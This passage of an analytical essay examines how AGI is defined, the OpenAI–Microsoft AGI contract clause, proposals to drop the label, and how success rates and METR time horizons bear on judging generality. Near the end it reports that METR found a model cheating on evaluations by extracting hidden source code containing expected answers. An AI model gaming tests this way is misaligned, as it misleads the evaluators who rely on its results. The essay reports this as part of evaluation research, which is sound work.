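The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, adds that expectations of AGI sustain investment in the data centres that the largest companies need. It compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the American government spent a billion dollars hoping for general advances in machine intelligence. The programme failed even by its own standards. It began before anyone had proposed the term "AGI", so governments can evidently make the same mistake without the term.

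Some statements by executives fit the critics' account. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term", although large deals with Microsoft still depended on it. According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set themselves the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant when the time came, which would make the goal hard to miss.

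But this evidence shows who benefits from vagueness, not who caused it. "AGI" was already vague when Goertzel and his friends were choosing a book title, long before anyone could raise billions of dollars with it. A vague term can also be expensive for powerful companies, as Microsoft had reason to fear. And some promises can be checked. In 2011, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, a forecast that people will be able to compare with events. The AI Now Institute's claim that talk of AGI hides the "shallowness" of current models was also more plausible in 2025 than after GPT-6's results on ARC-AGI-3.

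### A procedure for judging definitions

If every definition contains values and many of their authors have interests, an official could start by examining the definitions before examining any AI system. J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in Mexico, proposed a way to do this in June 2026. The Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI, or DAF-AGI, first scores a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

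1. **Testability.** Could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
2. **Breadth.** Does the definition require ability in varied areas that someone fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for?
3. **Autonomy.** Is it clear whether the system has to act on its own? A definition scores high for any clear answer, including "no".
4. **Comparison.** Is it clear which people, or what other standard, the system has to match?
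5. **Stability.** Does the rule keep its meaning over time, with a record of changes and no changes applied to results that are already known?

There is no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework should reveal. The second step is an audit, which also produces no score. In it, the official records who wrote the definition, who has a stake in the verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. If a company writes the definition, profits from the verdict and also certifies the result, the official knows that nobody independent has checked it, though the company's interest doesn't make the definition false.

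In the audit of OpenAI's charter, Aguilera Briones finds that the company could gain from declaring that it has AGI, which might help it raise money, or from denying it, which might help it avoid regulation. The charter also names nobody to certify that a system meets the definition, and it provides no appeal. The ARC tests fare better because a non-profit runs them through a public competition with disclosed prizes, although the same people design the tasks and decide when to change them.

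Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to the strong claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many individual cognitive tasks. The claim summarizes an argument that was common between 2023 and 2025 rather than quoting anyone, and the evidence comes from 2024 and 2025.

| Type of definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Does the claim pass? |
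|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (a composite of common formulations) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
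| Learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

A sixth position, that nobody should set a single threshold for AGI, gives no verdict. The claim passed only under the performance-based definition, which had the worst profile of the five. Aguilera Briones explains that the claim, like the Hendrycks definition, uses a comparison with a "well-educated adult", but omits that definition's demanding requirement that a system match the adult in every area. A reader who notices only the comparison may think a system has passed a much harder test than it has.

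This diagnosis is useful, but the result is weaker than it looks in the table. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the strong claim, devised the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether a second person would give the same scores. Four of the five types are represented by a published definition, but the performance type has only the composite, and any composite of loose popular statements will score badly for precision. Someone who believes that AGI has arrived could write a stricter version, with a fixed list of tasks and a named comparison group, that would score higher.

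Some of the evidence is also out of date. The "no" under the learning definition is based on ARC-AGI-2 scores from 2025. The newest models have far surpassed those scores, so the "no" may not apply to them.

A critic could apply the framework to its own author, who also has values and would gain professionally if governments adopted it. Aguilera Briones accepts this, but replies that the framework doesn't determine whether any system is AGI, and that others can challenge its rules. The reply is fair, but it also means that the framework can't settle which definition to use, so an official who has filled in the whole table still has to decide which row to use.

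### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows what can happen when a large amount of money depends on whether a technology is judged to be AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the contract's AGI clause to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The two companies then needed a way to tell when the technology stopped being "pre-AGI", and Willison notes that the definition in OpenAI's April 2018 charter was not concrete enough for that.

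At first, the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent were to decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, according to a page on the company's website that VentureBeat quoted in November 2023. The resulting system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Three of the directors worked for OpenAI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thought the debate about the board was a distraction because arguing over who should declare AGI lends legitimacy to the claim that AGI is possible.

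This arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI too early, to free itself from Microsoft, and gave Microsoft a reason to deny that a real AGI was one, to protect its licence. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and describes OpenAI's power to decide alone as a possible source of leverage.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a second condition, from an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this was in addition to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the condition made an early declaration of AGI much harder.

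Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of generality or success. A system that gets 60% of office tasks right and costs almost nothing to run could earn $100 billion if millions of firms paid for it and had their staff correct the rest. A much better system might never earn that much if five competitors sold equally good ones and drove down the price. The condition also referred to the ability to generate profits, not to profits already received, so somebody would still have had to judge whether a system had that ability.

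The clause soon became an obstacle for OpenAI as well. DatacenterDynamics relayed a Financial Times report that the company was discussing removing the clause because it could hinder raising money from Microsoft and other large technology firms. Altman said OpenAI would have picked a different structure if it had known how much capital it would need.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The verdict mattered less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. The announcement did not include the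 definition of AGI that the panel would apply.

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, its licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was dead. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement. OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes how the non-profit appoints and replaces the company's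 directors, but doesn't assign the directors to decide whether AGI has been achieved.

The early years of this history support the view that recognition is what counts, because a board's declaration could have ended a valuable licence even if every researcher outside the company had disagreed. The later years count against it, because two companies with a great deal at stake dropped a rule under which one party's acceptance was enough. They added a measure of profit, then outside experts, and finally made the payments independent of AGI. The public documents don't explain why, as Aguilera Briones warns, and the last change may have had purely commercial reasons. But a panel that has to verify a declaration needs a standard other than its own acceptance.

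Microsoft and OpenAI could also renegotiate the term when it stopped suiting them. A country that copies a company's definition into its laws has no say when the company revises it. Aguilera Briones calls such countries "definition-takers" and gives Latin America as an example, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI. Such countries don't need to write every definition themselves. A government with a few capable analysts could adopt a foreign definition, record where it fits local needs badly and refuse particular revisions, which costs far less than building data centres.

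### Acceptance for reasons other than ability

People in institutions may be impressed by a system for reasons that have little to do with its success rate. Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, proposes that users credit a chatbot with a mind because of how it behaves towards them, not how well it does tasks. The hypothesis is about people attributing an inner life to a system, which is different from a board or a government accepting it as AGI.

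Cochinescu names four kinds of chatbot behaviour that could have this effect: seeming to exist between conversations, admitting doubt and changing its mind, having a recognisable voice that doesn't repeat itself, and treating a particular user as special. Users would notice these mainly through the chatbot's messages, especially if it sometimes writes first or varies the timing of its replies. In a proposed experiment, two chatbots would use the same model, but only one would contact people without being prompted. If users credited that one with more of a mind but rated the two as equally competent, ability could not explain the difference.

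Nobody has yet run these experiments, and Cochinescu, who operates a companion app with some of these features, has an interest in the result. The existing evidence is mixed. Colombatto and Fleming found in 2024 that ordinary users attribute some consciousness to language models, with heavier users attributing more. Another study found that varying the delay before a chatbot replies can make it seem more human. But in an earlier experiment, characters in a virtual world were no more believable when they acted on their own initiative.

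Even as a hypothesis, it suggests a risk in judging a system by conversation. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" may seem honest, but Cochinescu separates the habit of expressing doubt from being right about when to doubt. If an adviser expresses doubt about a random quarter of its answers, a client who checks only those will find about a quarter of the errors. A minister might trust that adviser more than one that never expresses doubt, although the warnings carry no information. Officials could reduce this risk by having assessors mark the finished work without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it.

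### Why "fake" needs an outside standard

If being accepted as AGI by powerful institutions were all it took to be AGI, those institutions would have nothing to consider when deciding whether to accept a system. A minister who asked whether the system was AGI would only be asking whether the government would call it that. Test results and expert advice couldn't count for or against the answer. Yet institutions regularly ask for such evidence, which suggests that they are trying to get the answer right.

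The literal view also gives contradictory answers when an investor accepts a system as AGI and a court rejects it. A defender can reply that the system is AGI for the investor and not for the court, just as a coin can be legal tender in one country and not in another. That removes the contradiction, but then the investor and the court have no reason to think they disagree.

AGI differs from money because a banknote works as long as people accept it, while an AI system can't prepare a tax return correctly just because a ministry believes it can. A medical licence is a better comparison. A medical board makes someone a licensed doctor by granting the licence, which is valid even if the board made a mistake, but the licence doesn't give the doctor the competence that patients need. "AGI" can likewise mean a status that institutions grant or an ability that a system has. A fake AGI has the status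 without the ability, which is possible only if someone can judge the ability separately from the status.

A critic who calls a system fake AGI can often judge it by the standard of the institution that accepted it. If a ministry accepts a system as AGI because it expects the system to match an average caseworker at 40 kinds of task, anyone can test it on those 40. If it matches the caseworker at only 22, the ministry's verdict is false by its own standard, even if the ministry and the critic disagree about what intelligence is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could object that any outside standard contains values, so a person who calls a system fake is only preferring one set of values to another. Choosing a standard does involve values, but the charge that a system is fake doesn't require a neutral standard.

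This approach doesn't work if the institution never stated what it expected, or if it chose a standard so low that almost any system would pass. Auditing who wrote the standard and who gains from it would help expose one that is too low, but only a more demanding standard can show how much the system lacks.

The Microsoft contract shows that a verdict can be both binding and false. Suppose that in early 2026 the expert panel had verified a declaration of AGI for a system that outperformed people at only 30% of economically valuable work. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have ended under the contract, but the system would still have been a fake AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter.

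## The view that the label should be dropped

A system can be fake AGI only if something would count as real AGI. Several critics doubt that anything would, because they think no single threshold separates AGI from other AI. In their view, people who sort systems into true, partial and fake AGI make the same mistake as people who announce that AGI has arrived, since both assume that such a threshold exists.

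Critics give several independent reasons for dropping the label. One is that listeners can no longer tell what a speaker means by "AGI". Others are that reaching AGI would not change the world suddenly, that AGI is a bad goal for research, and that governments should watch for particular dangers rather than for AGI.

### Definitions that come apart up close

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that "AGI" had once been useful. In the early 2000s, when all working AI was narrow, people could use the term for something far more capable without needing to know exactly what it was. Toner compares the concept to a "fuzzy cloud", which can serve as a landmark from far away but not once you are inside it.

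AI systems have improved more at some tasks than others, so years may pass between meeting one definition of AGI and meeting the next. If progress had been even, a single system might have met most definitions at about the same time. Toner describes three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain.

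*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced very different median forecasts for two similar definitions: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some gap makes sense, because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. But the wording of a question can shift forecasts of the same milestone by 10 to 15 years, so the 69-year gap is not a precise measure of the difference between the definitions.

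Better definitions would not end the argument either. The same report finds that people in the same organisations who look at the same data still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Toner's claim is consistent with this, since she argues only that the word now adds confusion to whatever real disagreement exists.

### Why reaching AGI might change little at first

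*AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and it changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither a clear sign of success nor an immediate effect. Even a very capable system affects the economy only after firms have built products around it, trained their staff and reorganised their work, which took decades with electricity and computing.

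They also argue that every kind of definition fails to identify a milestone:

- **Effects on the world.** No laboratory can test whether a system meets the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, because the result depends on what people allow the system to do. An AI can't replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run experiments on patients.
- **Inner workings.** Researchers can't easily observe whether a system understands the world as people do, and systems have passed substitutes such as the Turing test without having the humanlike qualities that the tests were meant to detect.
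- **Test scores.** Developers can aim at a test and produce a system that passes it without being much use.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in hindsight, and that a company's declaration of AGI is not "actionable". This is good advice, but people may still act on a declaration without good reason, which is why fake AGI is a problem. Until April 2026, a declaration could have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that companies have enormous incentives to declare AGI.

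They are more useful on the difference between capability, the tasks a system can solve, and power, what it can change in the world. People decide how much power a system gets. A system that is right six times in ten could easily do more harm approving benefit claims unsupervised than a much better system that only advises a ministry's staff.

The prediction of slow adoption is more plausible for hospitals than for the AI industry. Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies face little regulation and already automate as much of their own research as they can. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might improve itself rapidly and want early warning of it. They accept that this milestone could matter but say that definitions of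 AGI don't capture it.

### AGI as a goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to making AGI the single distant aim of a whole field. They describe six "traps" that this goal makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which researchers assume they have the same aim because they use the same word. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a system's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. A system advertised for every purpose has no normal operating conditions to test it under, unlike a bridge, which an engineer can test under the loads it will carry.

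In the "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal of little merit because of money, fashion or luck. For example, they chase the top score on a benchmark for prestige. The remaining traps are poor scientific method, hidden value judgments, and the exclusion of other disciplines and of the people whom AI affects. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

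They consider the reply that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. They grant that DeepMind's levels avoid some of the traps and that later proposals might avoid more. But they think "intelligence" and "generality" suggest so much that the words will encourage exaggeration however carefully researchers define them.

Most of the traps predate the pursuit of AGI and also affect other research. Researchers competed for benchmark scores in image recognition, for example. The paper gives examples of AGI making the traps worse but does not measure how much worse. If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, but there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers.

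In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues also reject AGI as an aim, partly because they doubt that people are truly general. But they replace it with another single aim, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is the kind of substitution Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to avoid.

An argument about goals can't show that AGI is impossible to recognise. Someone may think that cloning people is a terrible aim for biology and still know what a human clone would be. This is therefore the weakest objection to the idea of fake AGI.

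### Watching for particular dangers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the term AGI is a problem because governments might wait for AGI before acting. An AI could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. They want policy to depend instead on three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research and development without human help.

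*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends triggers that officials can observe. If AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments would revise any plans that assumed slow progress.

This approach reveals a risk in the word "fake", which may suggest that a system with moderate success rates is harmless. Suppose an AI succeeds in 20% of its attempts to break into a power company's network. A firm that wanted a dependable employee would reject it, but an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success, because the chance of ten failures is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real attempts may fail for a shared reason, which would lower the figure, and defenders may notice the early ones, but a 20% success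 rate may still be enough for an attacker.

*Superintelligence Strategy* said that AGI had no clear finish line. Seven months later, Hendrycks helped to set one, the 100% score described earlier. The two positions are compatible if the score measures progress and governments don't wait for AI to reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define some strategically important types of AI, which they say could arrive before or after AGI.

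### What would replace the word

Their list includes "Pandemic AI" and "Replacement AI". Cotra proposes the "self-sufficient AI population". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, uses milestones that include the "Automated Coder" and "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI. Each term is more specific than "AGI" but still not fully defined.

| Term | Definition | What remains unclear |
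|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can do all the coding for a project to build AGI, replacing its coding staff | Which parts of the staff's work count as coding |
| TED-AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Which tasks are cognitive, and how many exceptions "virtually all" allows |
| Self-sufficient AI population | AI systems, with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep copying themselves if every human died | Whether the last few human workers are replaceable |
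| Pandemic AI | Can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | How often it must succeed, and with how much human help |
| Replacement AI | Does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | How many tasks "almost all" covers |

TED-AI is nearly AGI under a new name. It specifies whom to compare the system with but keeps the phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks", which people already disagreed about. Cotra calls such phrases "bloodless" and says that people interpret them in very different ways. Her own milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, is harder to misread. In January 2026 she thought that it might be reached within five years and more likely than not would be within ten. She expected many people who say that AGI is already here to find this forecast crazy, which shows how much people had disagreed while using the word "AGI".

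Replacing "AGI" with more specific terms shows how many different claims the label can cover. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Huang said that "AGI has arrived", according to the AGI Society. This could mean "GPT-6 Astra can work out simple, unfamiliar games and usually needs fewer actions than people do." ARC Prize's results support that claim, but it would not give a tax office reason to change its staffing. In TED-AI terms, Huang's statement could mean "Astra is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which would justify enormous changes but goes far beyond those results. In Cotra's terms, it could mean "If everyone died tomorrow, AI systems would keep the power stations running and build new chips", which is plainly false.

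A critic should also be able to restate a charge of fake AGI without the word "AGI". In the ministry's case, the critic can say that the system matched caseworkers at only 22 of 40 kinds of task. "AGI" is then only shorthand, and dropping it would not prevent the error, since a board could just as easily accept an "Automated Coder" whose programs fail four times in ten.

Toner, like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, would keep one broad term, "superintelligence", for AI that is far more capable than people at nearly everything. Toner admits that this term is also fuzzy but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for the term to be useful. That may not last, because a term that impresses investors will attract people who want to apply it early. 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026) reports that executives at Microsoft and Nvidia have used the word on earnings calls, and Tom's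 Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* complains that the new name doesn't make the description accurate.

### The drive to the Bay Area

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared the pursuit of AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. From across the country, "the Bay Area" is a good enough direction. Close to the end, the driver has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, and "the Bay Area" is too vague to help, although it was still a real destination.

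A LessWrong post from January 2025, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, made a similar comparison with travellers on holiday to New York, who start arguing about theatres and seats only as they get close. The post concluded that the dispute about AGI shows that AGI is near. That doesn't follow. As one commenter replied, people also disagree about what the second coming will look like. Irving's point doesn't depend on that inference.

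Irving's comparison shows that a concept with blurred edges can still refer to something. It also shows how a system can correctly be called fake AGI without a precise threshold. A driver who stops in Nevada and says she has reached the Bay Area is wrong under any reasonable definition of the Bay Area. Similarly, a system that falls short of every serious definition of AGI is not AGI, even if nobody can say exactly where AGI begins.

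Toner could accept all of this, since her image of a fuzzy cloud is nearly the same. She says that the word is no longer useful for giving directions, not that it never referred to anything. The comparison also assumes that the possible destinations are close together, as Oakland and San Francisco are, but o3 with tools is very far from an AI that could run civilisation. If the definitions are that far apart, a system can clearly meet one and be nowhere near meeting another, so "fake" has a clear meaning only after the critic has chosen a definition.

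Todd defends the threshold differently. He accepts that generality and capability are continuous and that any cut-off is arbitrary, but he thinks human level is the natural place to draw the line. An arbitrary line can be useful if everyone applies the same one. The age of majority works this way within a country, although nobody matures overnight at 18. But there is no agreed threshold for AGI, or even agreement on which people "human level" refers to.

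### A word that other people keep using

Officials who stop saying "AGI" will still have to interpret the term. OpenAI's charter uses it to define the company's mission, and METR notes that several companies have said they intend to build AGI. In September 2026 Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Even the AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder by the work of an "AGI project". Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their AGI trigger, but a court would still have to decide what the term meant in any contract that kept it. Toner herself doesn't expect the term to disappear overnight.

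Rejecting the term AGI can also help a company market itself. Alexandre Lebrun, who runs AMI Labs, which he founded with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, opposes talk of AGI and says the firm doesn't chase labels. 商傳媒 suggests that this may help present AMI Labs as the scientific alternative to its rivals. The same article, from July 2026, reports that Huang thought AGI was five years away, although he had said in March that it had already been achieved. Huang may have had two definitions in mind, or the article may have repeated an old remark, and a minister who had stopped using the term would still need to find out which.

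## How much success counts as general

A system that completes 60% of its tasks may be unable to do some kinds of work at all, may do every kind of work but only when the task is easy, or may fail unpredictably at tasks it has completed before. Only the first of these systems clearly lacks generality. Anyone who calls a system fake AGI because of its moderate success rate therefore needs to know which tasks it fails and whether it fails them every time.

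### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a way to measure capability and generality separately. They plot the share of tasks a system completes against task difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve, so it shows how far the system's success extends to harder tasks. Generality is how closely the curve resembles a single step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure beyond it.

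If *h* is difficulty and ψ(*h*) is the share of tasks completed at that difficulty, then

capability = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

spread = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − capability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

A perfect step has a spread of zero, which makes its generality infinite. Spread grows when a system fails easy tasks but completes harder ones.

Suppose a set of tasks ranges in difficulty from 0 to 10, with equally many at each level. An office assistant program completes every task up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder. Its capability is 3 and its spread is zero, so it is fully general but weak. A specialist program completes every task in six of the ten fields and none in the other four, so its success rate is 60% at each level. Its capability is 6, twice the assistant's, and its spread is 4.9, so it is strong but narrow.

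Capability and generality also vary separately among real test-takers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series and missed simple ones that followed a different pattern. In another test, 496 people each attempted 23 mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), and about 13% of the people did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

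The method's main weakness is that it needs a scale of difficulty, and different scales give different results. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, the most general program was a type of decision tree under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, under another. The problem is worse for AGI, because someone has to decide whether a tax return is harder than a bedtime story before putting both on one scale.

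### Three systems with the same score

Two very different systems could also score the specialist's 60%. A sound generalist completes every task up to difficulty 6 and none above it. An erratic generalist has a 60% chance of success on every task, whatever its kind or difficulty, and regardless of how its other attempts went.

| System | Tasks up to difficulty 6 | Tasks above difficulty 6 | Share of tasks completed at least once in five tries | Share of tasks completed five times out of five |
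|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sound generalist | 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic generalist | 60% | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The sound generalist's failures show limited capability, not limited generality, since a ministry could rely on it completely for the easier work. The specialist is less general because it is useless in whole fields.

The erratic generalist is harder to classify. Its range is as wide as possible, so in the ordinary sense it is general but not competent. But the formula gives it the same spread as the specialist, because it uses only the average at each difficulty. The ordinary description seems better, since a buyer of the specialist would need a list of fields to avoid, while a buyer of the erratic generalist would need someone to check everything. To tell the two systems apart, evaluators have to repeat the same tasks and break down the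 results by field.

A moderate success rate may also count against neither quality if the tasks are so hard that skilled people do no better, as with mathematics problems that almost no one can solve.

### Repeated attempts and chains of steps

The last two columns of the table assume that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is then *p*ᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

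| Success per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 24% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A salesperson could truthfully tell a board that the first system solves 99% of its tasks within five tries, and a critic could truthfully reply that it gets through five runs without an error only 8% of the time. The 99% figure is relevant to someone who can recognise a good answer and discard the rest, and the 8% figure to someone who will act on every answer.

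The right-hand column also applies to a job with five steps that must all succeed. To process a permit application, a system might have to read the form, find the applicant's record, apply the rule, calculate the fee and write the letter. If it gets each step right 75% of the time, it completes 24% of the applications correctly. Longer jobs need much higher accuracy per step. Even at 95%, a chain of twenty steps succeeds only 36% of the time, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out. This fits evaluators' observation in early 2025 that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

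These calculations fail when one cause affects several attempts or steps. A model that has learned an outdated tax rule will apply it every time, so retrying doesn't help. In a chain of steps, a shared cause can improve the result. If a system either understands an application and gets all five steps right, or misunderstands it and gets all five wrong, a 75% success rate per step produces correct results 75% of the time. But an early mistake, such as finding the wrong applicant's record, can make later ones more likely, and then the result may be worse than 24%. A system that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the multiplication suggests.

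Real models fall between the extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate was 50%. Five tries would then produce at least one success on about 66% of the tasks and five successes on about 34%. If each try at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, those figures would be 97% and 3%.

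### METR's time horizons

To measure AI progress, METR rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. Its staff pay skilled professionals to complete software tasks, record how long successful attempts take, and then run AI agents on the same tasks. They fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work alone.

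The 50% horizon roughly measures how far an agent's success extends, and the gap between the two horizons shows how gradually that success fades. The two horizons would be equal for a system with a perfect step-shaped curve. Metavert took these figures from METR's data file on 6 October 2026.

| Model (2026) | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
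| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6 hours) | 70 minutes (27–170 minutes) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6 hours) | 90 minutes (52–159 minutes) |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8 hours) | 54 minutes (24–109 minutes) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1 hours) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7 hours) |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini's time horizon at a 50% success rate, but Gemini's is longer at 80%. The intervals overlap so much that this reversal could be due to chance, but it shows why a buyer should choose a success rate before comparing models.

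Huxiu reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. Almost a month later, METR's file contained no figures for Astra, and both numbers exactly match those for Opus 4.6. The article most likely attributed an older model's results to Astra.

The fitted curve lets us estimate the horizon at other success rates. METR (2026) gives the formula

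horizon at success rate *p* = *H* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

where *H* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The figures for Opus 4.6 imply that β is about 0.6. Its horizon would then be about 18 minutes at 90% success and 19 seconds at 99%. The last figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, an official who hears "12 hours" and imagines an employee who dependably finishes a day's work has misunderstood the number badly.

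Human time is also an imperfect scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them.

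With newer models, evaluators have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual harness, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert reports that Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if evaluators excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. For most employers, the relevant count is the one that treats cheating as failure, because ordinary work has no hidden answer to copy.

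METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program could check the result. But when the models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. That failure counts against generality, since the same models do well on software tasks that take people many hours.

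### Humanity's First Exam

Long software tasks are hard for most people, so failing them does not count heavily against a model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers ran each model six times on every question and estimated how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times.

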